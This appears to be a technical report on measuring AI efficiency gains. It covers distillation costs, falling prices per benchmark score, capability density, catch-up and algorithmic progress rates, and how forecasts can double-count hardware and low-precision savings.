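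In the other common method, the teacher responds to a set of prompts and the student trains on the responses as ordinary text. Each response contains only one token per position, so it carries less information than the full probabilities, but the developer needs access only to the teacher's text output. The amount of text can be small. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, into smaller ones. By comparison, Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens.

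### When distillation saves compute

The largest controlled study of distillation in pretraining is by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. The researchers, most of them at Apple, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted the student's loss with

L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

where L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S the student's parameters and D_S the number of tokens it learns from. The constants differ from those of the ordinary scaling law. The second term measures how far the student falls short of imitating its teacher, and it shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training. The teacher's size and training data matter only through their effect on its loss.

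Beyond some point, improving the teacher makes a small student worse, because the teacher's probabilities become harder for the student to imitate. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

Whether distillation saves compute depends on which costs count. Using the usual approximations, the total is

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. The three terms are the student's training, the teacher's predictions on the student's text, and the teacher's own training. (Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact count, because attention takes up a significant share of the work in small models with long inputs.) For illustration, suppose a student with 1 billion parameters learns from 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens.

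| Costs counted | Total FLOP | Multiple of the student's training |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 6.0 × 10^20 | 1 |
| Plus the teacher's predictions | 2.0 × 10^21 | 3.3 |
| Student's and teacher's training | 6.5 × 10^21 | 10.8 |
| All three | 7.9 × 10^21 | 13.1 |

If the compute spent on the teacher is not counted, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain compute budget, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that budget, ordinary training does as well or better. If the developer has to train the teacher too, ordinary training always gives a lower loss for the same total compute. Busbridge and colleagues say this should be expected, because otherwise training through another model would work better than training directly for the goal.

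Distillation can therefore save compute when a teacher already exists or has other uses. In the example, splitting the teacher's training compute across 20 students would add about 50% to each student's training compute.

These results concern prediction loss on English web text. They do not directly cover a student model that learns to reason from written answers, although many developers now use distillation this way.

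Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, measured the energy used to distill an OLMo 2 model with 32 billion parameters (the teacher) into three smaller models (the students). They included the energy the teacher used to produce predictions or written answers, but not the energy used to train it. They measured each student's quality as the average share of the teacher's benchmark scores that it reached.

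| Student | Ordinary fine-tuning | Teacher's probabilities | Teacher's written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.0 kWh, quality 0.69 | 16.9 kWh, 0.70 | 16.7 kWh, 0.71 |
| 7 billion | 19.5 kWh, 0.90 | 28.4 kWh, 0.78 | 28.3 kWh, 0.79 |
| 13 billion | 34.6 kWh, 0.99 | 42.5 kWh, 0.82 | 40.7 kWh, 0.85 |

Distillation added 6 to 10 kilowatt-hours in every case, which more than doubled the energy for the smallest student. Reusing the teacher's outputs for many students would avoid most of this extra energy use, but it would not fix the lower quality of the two larger students. Those students also had little to gain from the teacher, since the 13-billion-parameter one already reached 99 percent of the teacher's quality with ordinary fine-tuning. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about learning from a much stronger model.

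### What DistilBERT's 3 percent leaves out

DistilBERT, released in 2019, is a standard example of what distillation can save. It has 66 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million, and runs about 60 percent faster. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it scored 77.0, which is 97 percent of BERT's 79.5. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* reports that training DistilBERT took only 3 percent of the compute used to train BERT.

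That figure probably comes from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later model that follows BERT's design but was trained for much longer. Sanh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 8 chips for about 90 hours, or about 720 chip-hours. They report that RoBERTa took 1,024 chips of the same type for a day, or 24,576 chip-hours, so DistilBERT took about 2.9 percent as much. They do not say how much compute BERT itself took.

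Even with the right model in the comparison, the figure would leave out the cost of training the teacher, as Epoch AI notes in the same article. Epoch AI says a full count would include the cost of training the student, training the teacher and generating the teacher's outputs. Sanh and colleagues also initialized DistilBERT with every second layer of its teacher, BERT. When they started from random weights instead, the average GLUE score fell by 3.7 points. Removing the teacher's probabilities from the loss lowered it by 3.0 points. Much of what DistilBERT gained from BERT therefore came from weights that someone had already paid to train.

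A recent comparison has the same problem on a larger scale. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 86 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. That slightly exceeded the 85.7 percent scored by a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that took nearly 60,000 times as much training compute. The larger model has only 29 times as many parameters, so it would need to have seen about 2,000 times as many tokens to account for the rest of the ratio. This makes sense only if the compute figure for the smaller model covers the final distillation step and omits the model's earlier pretraining.

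*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) and the European Commission's draft guidelines both recommend counting teacher models. Producing written answers can also take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 used about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model.

The narrower count is still useful for some purposes. A company that can use someone else's model cheaply pays only the student's costs and the price of the teacher's outputs. The full count measures how much compute it took to create the capability in the first place.

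### The price of a fixed benchmark score

Distillation makes models cheaper to run, so part of its effect should appear in prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly the price of a given benchmark score falls. They took token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares models, for April 2024 to late 2025. They multiplied each price by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark, which gave the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted

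log(price) = b₀ + b₁ × log(score/(1 − score)) + b₂ × time

The coefficient b₂ gives the rate at which prices change for a fixed score. The main estimates use only models on the price-performance frontier, which excludes any model that came after a cheaper and better one. A separate estimate covers the trend for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many companies compete to run these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of computing. The last step removes a 30 percent annual fall in hardware costs.

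| Benchmark and models | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval | After hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science), all on the frontier | 5.3x | 2.4–11.5 | 3.7x |
| GPQA-Diamond, open models on the frontier | 4.6x | 2.2–9.6 | 3.2x |
| GPQA-Diamond, all open models | 1.2x | 0.6–2.4 | 0.85x |
| AIME-style mathematics, all on the frontier | 11.7x | 5.3–25.9 | 8.2x |
| AIME-style mathematics, open models on the frontier | 4.7x | 1.9–11.3 | 3.3x |
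| AIME-style mathematics, all open models | 2.7x | 1.4–5.2 | 1.9x |

(The intervals apply to the fall before the hardware correction.)

The headline estimate of about 3x a year comes from the two rows for open models on the frontier. It changes little if hardware improved by 49 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI found for performance per dollar from 2023 to 2025, since 4.6/1.49 is 3.1. The estimate depends much more on which models are included. Among all open models, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score hardly fell, and after the hardware correction it rose slightly. The 3x rate therefore suits a forecast of the best-value model's price, but it doesn't apply to the typical open model.

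The remaining 3x also includes several kinds of progress besides distillation, such as better training data, quantization and improved serving software.

Prices fell faster at higher levels of capability. The cheapest models in the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores fell in price by 31x a year, and those in the lowest range by 1.7x. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that distillation might be one reason, along with mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token.

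Estimates based on the price per token are often much higher. Epoch AI found that prices fell 9x, 40x and 900x a year at three levels of capability. Such estimates can mislead because newer models often generate more tokens. Qwen2.5-72B generates about 8.5 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis's set of tests, at a cost of about $3.40. The newer Qwen3-30B-A3B scores higher and took a ninth to an eleventh as much compute to train, but it generates about 60 million tokens as it reasons, at a cost of about $38.

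### Capability per parameter

Another measure tracks how much capability developers get from each parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's "capability density" as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count here is the number of parameters a reference model trained on a trillion tokens would need to match its benchmark scores. The researchers estimated it by first relating the reference models' size to their loss on benchmark answers, then relating that loss to benchmark scores. The effective parameter count used for low-precision training is different because it compares a model with a full-precision version of itself.

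Sun Maosong's team at Tsinghua University measured the capability density of 29 open base models, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. According to the university's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. That is growth of about 11x a year.

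Part of the increase in density comes from using more compute for training. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of it to larger and better training sets, noting that Meta's first Llama models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Under the scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the same loss as one with 23 billion parameters trained on a trillion. The smaller model's density would be 2.9 without any improvement in algorithms or data quality, but training it would take 15 times as much compute as training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. Rising density therefore means that inference takes less compute for a given capability, but it doesn't necessarily mean that training is more efficient.

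The trend also depends on which abilities the tests cover. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models, released from September 2023 to June 2026, on factual knowledge. Accuracy rose by 14.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. If density doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy among models of the same size should have risen by about 1.3 points a month. The observed gain was 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

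*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* presents this as falsifying the densing law. It is better evidence that the law has a limited scope, because the law was fitted to other tests, and density did rise on reasoning benchmarks between 2024 and 2026. Developers have apparently found ways to fit more reasoning ability into each parameter, but not more facts. Anyone forecasting that small models will soon match today's large ones should therefore specify the tasks.

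### Catch-up in training compute

Prices and density give little information about how much compute it takes to train a model that matches an earlier one. Scher (2025) estimated this directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time.

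| Index level | Models used in the fit | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11x |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8.6x |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210x |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17x |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26x |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16x |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000x |
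| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2.1x |

The median across all levels is 16x a year, and the average using Scher's own weights is 57x, rounded to 60x in the title. After also considering other evidence, Scher estimates 20x a year overall, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x.

The range of results shows how sensitive the method is. The 30,000x figure starts with Grok 3, an xAI model that used an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less. Scher points out that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Errors in the compute estimates also tend to inflate the trend, because a model whose compute is underestimated is more likely to set a record.

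A commenter argued that the results depended heavily on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Scher repeated the analysis without them, which lowered the weighted average from 57x to 44x and left the median at 16x. The commenter then withdrew the claim.

The same commenter gave three other reasons to think the estimate is too high. Developers may have tuned newer models more closely to benchmarks, and test questions may have leaked into their training data. Newer models are also more likely to reason at length, which raises their scores but takes more compute to run. Scher accepted the first two as important limitations but considers inference costs mostly unimportant for catastrophic risks, because a single task usually costs little. That reasoning doesn't apply to a forecast of economic use, where running costs matter.

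The two ended up fairly close. The commenter agreed that 3x a year was too low for catch-up progress, and the two forecasts for the year to September 2026 implied that compute would fall 13x and 20x.

Scher's method counts a distilled model's own training but not its teacher's. This is appropriate for estimating what a later developer has to spend, since better models will usually be available to learn from. However, the resulting rate does not measure the pace of improvement in training algorithms alone.

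| Measure | What is held fixed | Yearly gain | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark score, open models after hardware | about 3x in price | Applies to the price-performance frontier |
| Xiao and colleagues, updated | Benchmark score | about 11x in parameters | Includes longer training |
| Scher | Index score | 16x–60x in training compute | Leaves out teachers and running costs |

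These rates overlap heavily, so a forecaster should not multiply them. A small model distilled from a strong teacher could raise all three at once.

### How much of the fall comes from distillation

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, proposes that distillation is the main cause of the 3x annual fall found by Gundlach and colleagues. As the largest models improve, developers distil them into better small models, which reach scores that used to require a larger model. Byrnes presents this as a quick judgement by a non-expert and offers no statistical test.

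Distillation could explain why prices have fallen faster at high levels of capability. It could also explain the difference between reasoning and factual knowledge, if written solutions teach a method more efficiently than they teach thousands of separate facts. But training on better reasoning data from people could produce the same pattern.

Epoch AI's figures for DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen2.5 models distilled from it show how much one round of distillation can achieve. GPQA means the Diamond set, and parameter counts include only the parameters active for each token.

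| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter student needs about 2.6 times less arithmetic per token than its teacher. It nearly matches the teacher on MATH but scores 10 points lower on AIME and 12 points lower on GPQA. One round of distillation can therefore account for about a year's fall in price on easier tests, but not on harder ones. Distillation could sustain a fall of 3x a year only with a steady supply of better teachers or better methods.

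The best available test of Byrnes's claim would be to remove distilled models from the data and see whether the trend slows. Ho and colleagues did something similar in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Scher discusses. They excluded distilled models from their main estimate of algorithmic progress and found that including them gave similar results. This suggests that distillation does not explain the whole trend, but it is weak evidence against Byrnes because the study measures training compute rather than the price of inference. Developers also often don't disclose whether they distilled a model, so the main estimate probably still includes some distilled models.

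Another apparent counterexample comes from Xiao and colleagues, who compared several pruned or distilled models with their larger originals and found that only Google's Gemma 2 9B had a higher density. But Byrnes's explanation only requires students to outperform earlier models of their own size, not to be denser than their teachers. Gemma 2 9B was also among the densest models in the study, so distillation did help set the trend in at least one case.

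Distillation probably accounts for a substantial part of the fall in the cost of reasoning, but no one has shown that it accounts for most of it. Longer training, better data, mixture-of-experts designs and more efficient serving also lower prices. Settling the question would require price data for models whose developers disclose both their teacher models and their training data.

### Followers and the frontier

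*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient training: an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given capability, and a performance effect, in which a developer with a fixed budget can reach a higher capability. Distillation contributes much more to access than to performance, because a student model needs a teacher model that already has the capability.

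Suppose a leading developer uses 10^26 FLOP to reach a new capability, and catch-up progress is 16x a year. A year later, another developer can match it with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If a factor of 4 came from learning from the leader's model, the leader, which has no better model to learn from, can get at most 4 times as much out of its own 10^26 FLOP. Benchmark tuning and longer reasoning would reduce that factor further. This split between sources of progress is illustrative, and no one has measured it well.

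In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether followers can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods could put them ahead, and Epoch AI sees no reason to expect followers to do this faster than leaders. Testing ideas takes a lot of compute, and the richest companies can also hire the best researchers. Leaders can also copy methods from followers' papers.

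Training on the leaders' outputs helps followers the most. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on outputs from its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The evidence is thin. For example, Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training recipe.

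Distillation can reduce the compute needed by much more on a narrow test. In Epoch AI's comparison, distilling DeepSeek-R1 reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. This is another reason to be careful with catch-up rates based on a few benchmarks.

Followers also can't count on access to the best teacher models, because leading developers can keep their strongest models private or offer them only to selected customers. As Epoch AI notes, strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, so followers still have to do some of the expensive training themselves.

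Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. A steady lag shows that followers are improving about as fast as leaders, but not how fast either is improving. The lag measures how long ago the leaders had the capabilities that followers have now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time followers will need to reach today's frontier, which could be longer if leaders withhold their best models or the gap in compute widens.

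Leading developers also benefit from some of these techniques. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from the larger Behemoth, and cheaper models can generate more training data or free up chips for other work. But these gains are indirect and may be much smaller than the fall in the cost of matching last year's model. A forecast of frontier capabilities therefore needs its own estimate of training efficiency and should not reuse the rate at which that cost falls.

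## Dividing efficiency gains among hardware, data and algorithms

Forecasters usually multiply a growth rate for physical compute by a growth rate for efficiency, so a gain that appears in both rates counts twice. Compression is prone to double counting because it reduces the resources each operation needs, while most efficiency estimates count operations regardless of the resources they use.

### The eight-month halving time

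The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress in language models comes from Ho and colleagues. They collected results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023 and had enough information to use 231. Each result measures how well a model predicts text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection. Researchers had used these tests for many years, so Ho and colleagues could compare old and new models.

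Their formula treats a newer model as if it were larger, and had trained on more text, than it really did:

N_eff = N × exp(a × t)

D_eff = D × exp(b × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. Ho and colleagues put N_eff and D_eff into the scaling law in place of N and D, then found the values of a and b that best explain why later models predict text better than older ones of the same size. (This effective parameter count compares a model with older models, unlike the one for low-precision training.)

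Compute is about 6ND, so the growth rates of effective parameters (N) and effective data (D) add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If effective parameters doubled every 20 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 7.5 months, since 1/20 + 1/12 = 1/7.5.

The work's main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8x a year. The stated uncertainty differs greatly between versions.

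| Version | Halving time | Interval | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, preprint, preferred formula | 8.4 months | 95%: 4.5–14.3 | 2.7x (1.8–6.3) |
| Epoch AI, blog post | 8 months | 95%: 5–14 | 2.8x (1.8–5.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, published text, preferred formula | 6.1 months | 90%: 3.3–11.3 | 3.9x (2.1–12) |
| Ho and colleagues, published text, many formulas pooled | 7.5 months | 95%: 1.7–22.5 | 3.0x (1.4–133) |
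| Ho and colleagues, published abstract | 8 months | 90%: 2–22 | 2.8x (1.5–64) |

The narrower intervals are calculated as if the preferred formula were right. The wider ones also include uncertainty about which formula to use, so they are the better guide for a forecaster.

Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues warn that they never observe even a 10,000-fold gain between actual models in their data. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Epoch AI attributes 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to more compute and training data, and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms.

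The 22,000x also includes better training text, which the formula can't separate from better algorithms.

Similar estimates had earlier been made for image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) rebuilt 15 public models and found a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential model from 2012. Epoch AI converts this to a halving every 16 months. Its own estimate, based on about a hundred models, was 9 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. It found that Hernandez and Brown's method could give estimates that differed about tenfold, depending on the accuracy target. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute but may never reach a hard one, however much compute they use.

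The statistical method used for language models has a different weakness. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers may choose their compute budgets partly according to the quality of their algorithms, which the data do not fully record. If the developers with the best algorithms in any given year also train the largest models, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' benefit to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. It overestimates that progress if the best algorithms go with smaller budgets.

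Whitfill's summary, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes a simulation in which selection bias shifted the estimate by up to a factor of four in either direction. The summary also gives weak evidence that the published estimate is nine times too high. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, takes this to mean that algorithmic progress could be up to nine times slower, in which case compute needs would halve every six years.

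### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000x efficiency gain. They took a small modern transformer, undid individual improvements and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Undoing most of the improvements raised the compute needed by less than 2x each.

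They also compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, not the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separately measured gains, because the improvements partly overlapped. A forecaster who multiplies separately measured gains from low precision, sparsity and better architectures could overestimate their combined effect for the same reason.

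Adding estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers (which split text into tokens) brings the total to about 76x, which is still 290 times smaller than 22,000x.

Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger models. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9x at one level of loss to 29x at a lower one. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023, gives a total gain of about 3,360x:

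- 352x from replacing LSTMs with transformers
- 3.7x from following the balance between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, instead of an earlier rule that favoured larger models
- 2.6x from all the other improvements

On a logarithmic scale, transformers and the new balance account for 88 percent of the gain, and both matter more as compute grows.

The total of 3,360x corresponds to 2.1x a year. Gundlach and colleagues report a 6.5x gap between this total and the 22,000x of Ho and colleagues, but the 3,360x covers 2012 to 2023, while the 22,000x starts in 2014. Over the same 11 years as the 3,360x, growth of 2.8x a year would give a total about 28 times as large.

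If these results are right, measured algorithmic progress can continue without any new algorithms. If every developer had switched to transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing, while training runs kept getting larger, the advantage over LSTMs would have kept growing. A trend measured against LSTMs would therefore show steady progress, while one measured against 2018 transformers would show none. In the researchers' example, mixture-of-experts transformers gain 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but keep a constant 2x advantage over ordinary transformers.

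A forecast that starts from current models needs a rate of efficiency gains measured against current models. Multiplying compute growth by a rate measured against LSTMs counts some of the benefit of scaling twice. The LSTM-based rate would also fall if compute growth slowed.

The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for LSTMs, so the curves extend far beyond the data. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would greatly change the result. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that Ho and colleagues' data include many models of different sizes from after 2018. In principle, this lets the fit separate the effects of time and scale.

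Unlike the efficiency gain from switching to transformers, the gain from low precision does not seem to grow with the size of the training run. In the scaling laws of Kumar and colleagues and of Frantar and colleagues, a format's effective-parameter multiplier is the same at every model size, so moving to a new format gives a one-time gain.

### Data and model improvements tested separately

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran an experiment to separate the effects of better data and better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training recipe (architecture, optimizer and other settings) and a public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's. They trained small models using combinations of recipes and texts from different years, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

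At 10^19 FLOP, the best data improved compute efficiency by 12.0x over the 2019 baseline, and the best models by 3.7x. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a rough total of 44x, or 1.9x a year. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

The split may be different for frontier models. Patel and Han expect careful selection of text to matter most for small models, which have little capacity to spare. Larger models can absorb poorer text, and a developer who filters too strictly has to reuse the same text many times. Patel and Han also argue that better model designs helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, for example by preventing instability. A comparison at a small, fixed amount of compute misses most of that benefit.

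The choice of test also affects the result. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) discusses FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that lets a small model match GPT-2's score on the HellaSwag test with about a tenth as much training text. Part of that gain may come from the pages' resemblance to the test. Another part comes from using fresh text, since OpenAI apparently trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times. The analysis suggests that better text alone accounts for a gain of perhaps 2x to 4x.

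Patel and Han did not study synthetic text, so their 12.0x leaves out most of what distillation might add. Ho's broader estimate for Epoch AI includes distillation and counts all training compute, including the stages after pretraining. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves 10x a year, with an 80 percent range of 2x to 50x.

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a gain of 10x a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs have much in common. Ho thinks that better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of the difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, which implies a lower rate of 2x to 5x a year.

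The 10x guess suits a question about all improvements in training software, including those that trailing developers get from stronger models. The lower rates suit narrower questions about pretraining. None of these estimates includes the gain from reducing the resources each operation needs.

### What each unit of cost can register

A FLOP counts the same at any number of bits, so a study that counts FLOP can't detect the saving from a smaller format. If the format makes the model slightly worse, the study will detect the loss in quality and may record it as a decline in efficiency.

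Pruning can create the opposite error by making training look more efficient than it was. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and then removes half the parameters. A researcher who applies the 6ND rule to the pruned model would get 3 × 10^22 FLOP and wrongly credit the developer with a twofold gain in training efficiency.

Measuring training time on fixed chips captures efficiency gains that counting FLOP misses. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* analyses the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Any speedup beyond the fall in FLOP must come from faster operations, for instance through lower precision or better utilization. From 2024 to 2026, faster operations contributed only about 1.1x, and the fall in FLOP explained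 almost all the rest of the speedup.

This result suggests that FLOP-based studies miss little, but it doesn't apply well to large models on new chips. The contest started from software that engineers had already optimized, and all entrants used the same type of chip. Its models have only 124 million parameters, and small matrices gain less from low precision than large ones.

Measuring training costs in dollars captures the most efficiency gains, but those gains are hard to divide among causes. The same analysis compares the cost of about $43,000 to $50,000 to train the largest GPT-2 model in 2019 with the $672 cost of a replication in 2024. It attributes about 10x to cheaper hardware and 3x to using fewer FLOP. That leaves about 2.25x for better utilization and other savings that do not reduce FLOP.

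The hardware figure depends on the number format. It assumes 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, which is twice the chip's ordinary 16-bit speed. If the replication ran in 16 bits, as was usual at the time, hardware contributed only about 5x and the remainder doubles to 4.5x. The total saving is the same, but half of the supposed hardware gain has moved to software. (The inputs are rough, and the analysis warns that some could be off by a factor of four.)

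In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes gives a similar breakdown for nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 cost seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this reduction could consist of 6x from hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from optimizations for particular hardware and 8x from data. These factors are guesses that multiply to the right total, and other combinations would fit equally well.

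The table shows which gains each kind of study can measure. "Loss only" means the study can measure a decline in quality but not the cost savings.

| Study | Unit of cost | Low-precision training | Quantized inference | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, image recognition | Training FLOP | Loss only | No | Only if the sample includes students |
| Ho and colleagues | Training FLOP | Loss only | No | Only if the sample includes students |
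| Gundlach and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Training FLOP | No | No | No |
| Patel and Han | Training FLOP | No | No | No |
| Epoch AI, Ho's guess of 10x | Training FLOP | Loss only | No | Yes, usually without the teacher's cost |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Training FLOP | Loss only | No | Yes, without the teacher's cost |
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, speedrun | FLOP and chip time | Yes, in chip time | No | No |
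| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, nanochat | Dollars for training | Yes | No | Yes, as better data |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *The Price of Progress* | Dollars per benchmark run | No | Yes | Yes, mostly without the teacher's cost |
| Xiao and colleagues | Parameters | Loss only | Loss only | Yes |

Most of the well-known rates of efficiency gain are measured in FLOP, so a forecaster who uses them has to account for gains from low precision separately. A rate measured in dollars already includes those gains, along with the falling price of chips. *The Price of Progress* removes a general trend in hardware costs, but the rate that is left still includes most of a provider's savings from quantization.

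### Counting a new chip twice

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency improvements were worth about 4x a year, including both changes to a model's architecture and better ways of running it on hardware. Byrnes finds the figure hard to believe as a measure of algorithms alone. Byrnes roughly estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer total perhaps 10x, or about 30 percent a year, and suspects that some of the 4x is also counted as growth in compute.

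For example, a company might run its chips at 60 percent of their peak speed. When it buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and utilization drops to 40 percent. Engineers then restore it to 60 percent. The company could reasonably call this a 1.5x improvement, but an outside forecaster who multiplies the larger number of chips by their peak speed and by 60 percent has already counted it.

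In the other example, which concerns quantization, the company switches to a new chip that supports a smaller number format, and its staff adapt the training method so that the format does little harm to the model. Costs fall by a factor of 1.3. The forecaster records this as a 1.3x gain in the chip's operations per dollar, while the company reports it as a 1.3x algorithmic gain. Multiplying the two counts the same saving twice and gives 1.69x. After four such upgrades, the forecast would show a gain of 8.2x when the true one was 2.9x.

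The same mistake can happen within the hardware estimate. The run in the earlier example achieves 600 trillion operations per second in FP8. Its utilization is 30 percent when measured against the chip's FP8 peak and 60 percent when measured against its BF16 peak. Multiplying the FP8 peak of 2,000 trillion by the 60 percent figure gives 1,200 trillion, twice the real speed.

This mistake is easy to make with published utilization figures. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed 30 percent for an NVIDIA model in 2019, 46 percent for Google's PaLM in 2022, 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 39 percent for Llama 4 in 2025. The Llama 4 figure is a percentage of the chip's BF16 peak, and the same speed would be just under 20 percent of its FP8 peak.

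The list also supports Byrnes's argument. Utilization changed by less than a factor of two in six years, despite constant engineering work. Much of that work apparently went into keeping larger clusters of faster chips busy, so its benefit is already part of the growth in physical compute.

Some of this work could reasonably count as algorithmic, because fast 4-bit circuits are little use for training without methods that keep the model accurate. Better methods probably explain much of the difference between the 4-bit multipliers of Kumar and colleagues (0.19) and QuEST (0.70), and a developer could adopt those methods without buying anything.

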